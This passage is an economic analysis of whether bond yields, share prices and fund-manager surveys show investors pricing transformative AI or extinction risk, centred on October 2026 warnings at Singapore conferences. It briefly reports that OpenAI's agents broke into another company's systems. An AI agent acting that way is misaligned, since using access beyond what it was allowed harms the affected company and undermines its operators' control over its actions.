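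Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish based an argument on this weakness in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2024). They reasoned that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, real interest rates should be high, whether investors expected it to go well or badly. Long-term real rates were low when they first made the case in early 2023, so they concluded that investors expected neither outcome within about thirty years.

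They supported the growth half of the argument with data from many countries, where higher expected growth went with higher real interest rates. The extinction half is harder to check because humans have never gone extinct. For that half, they relied on studies in which people who expected to die sooner, or who feared nuclear war, tended to save less. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since someone who expects to die while their children live on is in a different position from someone who expects everyone to die.

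*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) applied the same reasoning to specific figures. On 10 May 2023 the real interest rate was 1.2 per cent for one year and 1.6 per cent for thirty years, and the paper called the one-year rate "utterly at odds" with human-level AI within twenty years. Its second test was whether investors had come to prefer things they can enjoy now, such as a beach house, over things that pay off later, such as a factory, as they should if they feared a bad outcome. It found that asset prices looked normal.

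I would put less weight on these levels than their users do.

With ρ at 1 per cent, θ at 1 and growth at 2 per cent, the formula gives a real rate of 3 per cent even with no extinction risk from AI. A rate of 1.6 per cent would require a yearly extinction risk of minus 1.4 per cent, which is impossible. Something else was clearly holding rates down, so changes in rates are more informative about that risk than their level.

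In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured how American bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. The fall appeared in ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds and in company bonds.

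By the formula, investors had either lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or decided that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. The second is possible if the new models disappointed people who had expected more. But there were few releases, and over several weeks a bond's yield also responds to inflation figures and central bank decisions. The result is a good reason to doubt that releases were frightening bond investors in those years. It can't show how investors would react to the much stronger models of 2026.

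Other objections concern the formula itself:

- A disaster that leaves survivors can push yields the other way. People who fear a terrible decade, as opposed to the end of everything, save more and want safe bonds, and this lowers the yield.
- The gains from AI may go to a few owners. A worker who expects to lose her job will save more even if the economy as a whole is about to boom.
- θ does two jobs. It measures both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to shift spending between years, and these needn't be the same. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses a similar framework to weigh faster growth against extinction, acknowledges this limitation. It still finds that society spends far too little on AI safety, but that is a conclusion about people's welfare and doesn't depend on what bond investors believe.

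Interest rates could also rise for a reason outside the formula, even if nobody feared extinction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a world in which the people who are rich when advanced AI arrives get control of most of its labour. Everyone therefore competes to accumulate wealth before then, and in the main scenarios one-year interest rates reach 10 to 16 per cent, against about 3 per cent without the competition.

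### Why high yields are not a measure of fear

Borrowing costs in major economies were at multi-decade highs in October 2026. Anyone who took the low rates of 2023 as proof that investors expected nothing from AI might conclude from the higher rates that investors have changed their minds.

The first problem is that most reported yields include inflation. If a bond yields 5 per cent and investors expect inflation of 3 per cent, the real return is 2 per cent. If they come to expect inflation of 4 per cent and the yield rises to 6, the real return is still 2 per cent, and nothing in the formula has changed. Fear of inflation was a large part of the BIS's explanation for the rise in yields in spring 2026.

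AI can also raise real rates even if investors don't fear it. Borrowing for data centres pushes rates up somewhat, as Dalio argued, and investors who expect AI to make the world richer have less reason to save.

Fear of extinction would produce a more specific pattern. Yields on long-term inflation-linked bonds would rise in every country with open financial markets, including those with little government debt and no AI industry. Growth forecasts would not change. Shares in water companies and supermarkets would fall along with those in AI companies, and households would save less. A surge of optimism about growth could also raise yields and reduce saving, but it would raise growth forecasts and probably share prices too.

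## Whether the mood among investors had shifted

Investors turned cautious in November, about a month after Reuters saw "a cautious shift in mood around the AI trade" in the warnings of 7 October. In the week of those warnings, Bank of America surveyed 161 fund managers, and they favoured technology shares more strongly than at any time since August 2020. By the time they turned cautious, prices had fallen, and they were worried about the cost of data centres rather than loss of control or bioweapons.

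### What would show a shift

Showing that the mood among investors had shifted requires an earlier measurement to compare with. Both measurements should cover the same kind of people, since engineers and pension managers would differ even if nobody had changed their mind. Investors should also have changed what they do with their money, which is stronger evidence than a warning on stage because selling a share that keeps rising can be very expensive.

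Reuters offered little evidence that the mood had shifted. In the version that AsiaOne carried, the only description of the earlier mood is a remark, with no date or source, that concerns had "once centred on frothy valuations". Other parts of the story suggest that investors were still confident. Reuters wrote that their faith in the AI trade had propped up the stock market, and Rohit Sipahimalani of Temasek said of the AI narrative, "Right now, it seems very strong."

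Reuters quoted four people from two conferences, but a few quotations chosen by a reporter can't show whether the mood had shifted. The Milken Institute had planned around 80 speeches, panels and roundtables. If those had 300 speakers and one in ten was gloomy about AI, a reporter could have found 30 warnings to quote even if the mood hadn't changed. The Milken summit's theme, "Leading with Intelligence", also encouraged talk about AI, which would produce more warnings even if the speakers were no gloomier than before.

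The reporter may have based the judgement on informal conversations at the conference as well as the four quotations, but readers cannot check this.

### Earlier stages in Singapore

The Milken summit was also in Singapore in 2025, so a count of the AI warnings on its panels that year would be a fair comparison, but nobody seems to have made one. The 2025 Forbes conference is a less useful comparison because it was in Jakarta, with a different local audience.

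Lawrence Wong gave a long interview at another business gathering in Singapore, the Bloomberg New Economy Forum, in November 2025. The transcript, *PM Lawrence Wong at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum Gala Dinner* (Prime Minister's Office Singapore, 2025), is mostly about tariffs, China, Taiwan, South-East Asia and rich foreigners. The worst case he described was a repeat of the 1930s, when countries retaliated against one another's tariffs. Eleven months later, he told the Forbes conference that no boom is forever and, CNA reported, discussed AI systems that go rogue.

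This apparently large change depends partly on what the interviewer asked. In 2025 John Micklethwait of Bloomberg News asked whether Singapore would have to choose between America and China, which Wong called "another favourite question". Wong's answers reflect Micklethwait's interests at least as much as Wong's own worries.

Loss of control had already been on a Singapore programme in May 2026, when Yoshua Bengio appeared at the Asia Tech summit in a session on building AI that the world can trust. The organisers warned in their description, ATxSG's *Fireside Chat*, that decisions about more capable and autonomous systems would have consequences that are "difficult to reverse". They wrote it before the event, so it shows what they thought worth discussing, not what Bengio said. The summit was hardly gloomy. Siew (2026), in *ATxSummit*, described a country rushing to become a place to test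 and adopt AI.

So the main fears of 7 October were all older than the conferences:

- Ray Dalio's bubble indicator was already high in October 2025, and by June 2026 he thought the market was close to the levels of 1929 and 2000.
- Bengio had taken the dangers of autonomous AI to a Singapore stage in May, and Vivian Balakrishnan had warned the United Nations about loss of control in September.
- Anthropic had tightened its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025.

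More people outside the field now had reason to talk about the risks of AI. Between July and early October, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, the heads of four labs called for slower development, and Reuters revealed that Anthropic would warn investors about existential risk. After these events, a minister could talk about loss of control in front of a thousand financiers without sounding eccentric.

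### Record prices and a narrow rally

On the eve of the conferences, investors were still paying more than ever for American technology shares. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) and dpa-AFX's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) give these closing levels for 6 October:

| Index | Close | Compared with its past |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 7,818.93 | Record close |
| Nasdaq Composite | 27,599.79 | Record close, the second in a row |
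| Nasdaq 100 | 31,224.47 | Record high during the day |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | 51,521.28 | About 5% below its August peak |

The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026) gives the comparison for the Dow, an index of 30 large companies. Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion. Jochen Stanzl of Consorsbank, a German broker, told dpa-AFX that the Nasdaq's high showed confidence in demand for AI.

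Investors had good reason to be nervous. The ten-year American government bond yielded about 5.28 per cent and the thirty-year bond about 5.65 per cent, close to levels last seen in 2002. The rally was also narrow. RYT9 reported that about half the shares in the Russell 3000 were down at least 20 per cent from their June highs. "The breadth of the rally has narrowed," wrote Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, head of equities at the Swiss bank UBS, though she still strongly believed in AI's growth.

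A narrow rally is a sign of weakness in the market, but it doesn't show that investors had become wary of AI. If they had, AI shares should have fallen first. Instead, other shares fell while the AI giants held up, so the market depended more on AI in October than in June.

On the day of the warnings, chip and AI shares pulled the Tokyo market down, and Seoul closed almost 2 per cent lower as technology shares fell. A one-day drop is normal for shares like these, and both markets closed too early for most of the conference remarks to have caused the declines.

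### What fund managers told Bank of America

Bank of America's monthly survey comes much closer to a proper test, because it puts many of the same questions to the same kind of people each time. The bank asks fund managers what they consider the biggest "tail risk", meaning an unlikely event that would do great damage. It also asks whether they are overweight in technology, meaning they hold more of it than the index they are measured against.

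The results are net figures, meaning the share of managers who are overweight minus the share who are underweight (Eastmoney, *美银全球基金经理调查*, 2026). If 50 managers in 100 hold more technology than their index and 13 hold less, the net figure is 37 per cent. It can fall to 12 per cent without any manager selling most of their technology shares.

The August figures below come from 许's *美银全球基金经理调查*, the September figures from 卜's *美银基金经理调查*, and most of the October figures from JRJ's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报* (2026). The November figures and the October figures for the two risks come from Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) and John's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (2026).

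| | August | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | 7–13 | 4–10 | 2–8 | 6–12 |
| Managers | 203 | 190 | 161 | 169 |
| Assets they manage | $581bn | $512bn | $453bn | $461bn |
| Biggest risk: AI bubble | 32% | 28% | 23% | 34% |
| Biggest risk: disorderly rise in bond yields | 27% | 33% | 31% | 13% |
| Net overweight in technology | – | 30% | 37% | 12% |
| Net overweight in shares | 56% | 49% | 44% | 41% |
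| Cash holdings | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The results of the October survey, which covers the day of the warnings, are close to the opposite of what Reuters described. Managers had increased their technology holdings since September, and fewer called an AI bubble the biggest risk than in either of the previous two months.

Small movements in the table mean little, because different managers may answer each month. For two random samples, the margin of error on the difference between two shares is about

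1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p is the share of managers who gave the answer and n is the number of managers. Between September and October the margin for the AI bubble answer is about 9 percentage points, so the fall from 28 to 23 per cent could easily be chance. Between October and November it is just under 10 points, and the rise was 11. The managers aren't a random sample, so this is only a rough guide.

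Each manager also names only one biggest risk, so the October answers don't prove that fear of an AI bubble had faded. A manager who feared a bubble in August and still feared it in October would no longer be counted in that row if he had come to fear bond yields more. When Bank of America asked directly, 45 per cent expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42 per cent did not.

The leading risks fund managers named over the four months were an AI bubble, bond yields, inflation and, in November, a failure by one of the big cloud companies to service its debts. Loss of control and bioweapons were not among the leading risks reported in any month. The managers' main concerns were still financial, though Reuters wrote that concerns had broadened beyond valuations, which may well be true of ministers and the founder of a drug company.

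### Signs of caution before October

The best evidence for Reuters's account comes from Asia. In September, 80 per cent of the Asian managers in Bank of America's regional survey said they needed clearer proof that companies were making money from AI before they would buy more AI shares. The proportion who thought share prices fully or more than fully reflected AI's benefits rose from 37 per cent in August to 55 per cent in September. These managers resemble the Milken audience more than the global sample does, and a reporter who talked to investors in Singapore in early October could well have noticed the change.

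But investors' mood had shifted before the conferences, and the shift was about prices and profits, which Reuters treated as the old concern.

Other signs were mixed. Managers had been reducing their overweight in shares as a whole since August. The proportion expecting a big cloud company to announce a cut in AI spending rose from 14 per cent in September to 30 per cent in October. Part of the rise comes from the longer period in the October question, which covered the next six months, into the spring of 2027, while the September question covered only 2026.

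Hedge funds were selling technology shares while concentrating their holdings in the largest companies. They sold more technology than any other sector in the week before the survey came out, according to Goldman Sachs data quoted by JRJ. The ratio of their bets on a rise in technology shares to their bets on a fall was lower than it had been for about five-sixths of the previous five years. Yet the Magnificent Seven, the group of giant companies that includes Nvidia and Microsoft, made up a record 22 per cent of hedge funds' exposure to American shares, up from 14 per cent in June. A fund that sells shares in a small software company to buy more Nvidia may be growing cautious about software rather than about AI.

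Goldman also found that insurance against a fall in the S&P 500 was very cheap, which would be unlikely if many investors were frightened.

### The IMF's warning against complacency

On 13 October, six days after the warnings in Singapore, the International Monetary Fund published its *Global Financial Stability Report* in Bangkok. The report listed a sell-off in AI shares, a jump in government bond yields and a major cyberattack as plausible triggers for trouble, The Business Times reported. It also cited "growing evidence" that AI might need less investment than companies had planned, or that the economic gains might be smaller than they expected.

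Investors' lack of concern was one reason the IMF was worried. It warned of "complacency", and Athanasios Vamvakidis, one of its deputy directors, said that global appetite for risk was very strong but that "resilience is not necessarily safety". The IMF probably would not have warned of complacency if investors had already turned cautious.

The IMF's main concern was debt, as the BIS's had been in June. The big cloud companies accounted for 10 per cent of the bonds that financially sound companies issued worldwide, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024. If AI investment slowed, investors who had borrowed might have to sell. The IMF asked governments to curb such borrowing where it was excessive.

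Share prices were already slipping. On the day of the IMF's warning, shares in the South Korean memory chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix fell sharply and pulled the main Asian share index to its lowest level since August.

### The turn in November

The Nasdaq lost more than 5 per cent in October, and shares sold off on 5 November, after the American midterm elections. By mid-November, an index of chip shares was 27 per cent below its early October level, according to Al Bayan's *«بنك أوف أمريكا»: أكبر خفض لرهانات الصناديق على أسهم التكنولوجيا* (2026).

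Bank of America began its November survey the day after the sell-off. The managers surveyed had cut their net overweight in technology by 25 points, the largest monthly cut since June 2006. Reuters reported that investors had "turned more cautious on technology stocks this month", which dates the change to November, not early October.

A record net 38 per cent of fund managers thought companies were investing too much, up from 33 per cent in September, which had equalled the previous record from February. And 52 per cent now expected a big cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that only 16 per cent wanted companies to invest more, the lowest share since May 2020, while 42 per cent wanted them to strengthen their finances and 33 per cent wanted them to pay more to shareholders.

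This was a real change of mood, because it showed both in comparison with an earlier measurement of a similar group and in a change in their holdings. It was limited to AI. Only 3 per cent of managers predicted a recession, and managers as a group held less cash than in October. They had moved some money into bonds, and worry about bond yields, which Dalio expected to burst the bubble, had dropped from 31 to 13 per cent. The ten-year yield had eased to about 5.19 per cent by 13 October.

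Michael Hartnett, the Bank of America strategist who runs the survey, said the euphoria was over. He didn't think managers were frightened enough for technology shares to be a bargain, because in the past the best time to buy had been when managers were underweight in them, and in November they were still overweight. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were more optimistic. Goldman forecast that the S&P 500 would reach 8,700 within a year, about 11 per cent above its record of 6 October, and Morgan Stanley thought AI spending could make 2027 a year for taking risks.

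The market peaked almost exactly when the Reuters story appeared, and neither Nvidia nor the S&P 500 had regained its record by 1 December. Some of the unease in Singapore may have been an early sign of that fall. But people had been warning of an AI bubble for a year while prices climbed, and one of those warnings was bound to come just before a fall.

Investors changed their expectations faster than economists did. After the sell-off, UOB and Maybank still expected the big cloud companies to increase their spending in 2027.

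### Old worries before a new audience

The best explanation for what Reuters heard is that people were talking more openly about old worries. Of the two investors it quoted, Dalio had been warning of a bubble for a year, and Sipahimalani described a danger he did not think was imminent, while Temasek, for its part, kept buying. Balakrishnan had made his case at the United Nations eleven days earlier. All three spoke to business audiences on the same day, and Reuters covered them in one story, which made separate, older worries look like a single new mood.

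Reuters' choice of what to report made the effect stronger. A reporter could have written a cheerful story about the same day, as The Business Times did about the panel on which Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw spoke. That doesn't make the Reuters story unfair, since warnings from a foreign minister and a state investor are usually more newsworthy than another panellist's optimism.

The Singapore FinTech Festival, the next big gathering in the city, adds little evidence either way. It ended on 20 November, after close to 70,000 people from more than 150 countries had attended. *Singapore FinTech Festival 2026 Concludes* (2026), the summary by Singapore's central bank, MAS, has a headline about new risks, new rules and new growth. A financial regulator would probably have written much the same in any year, so the fact that risks come first is weak evidence of pessimism.

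Anthropic's share sale is a better guide to whether safety fears had affected investors' decisions. The company priced its shares in the week after managers reported their largest cut to technology in twenty years, and it warned in its prospectus of government intervention, lawsuits and catastrophe. If those dangers had been driving investors out of AI, a frontier lab should have struggled to sell its shares. Anthropic sold them above its target range and raised more than any company before it.
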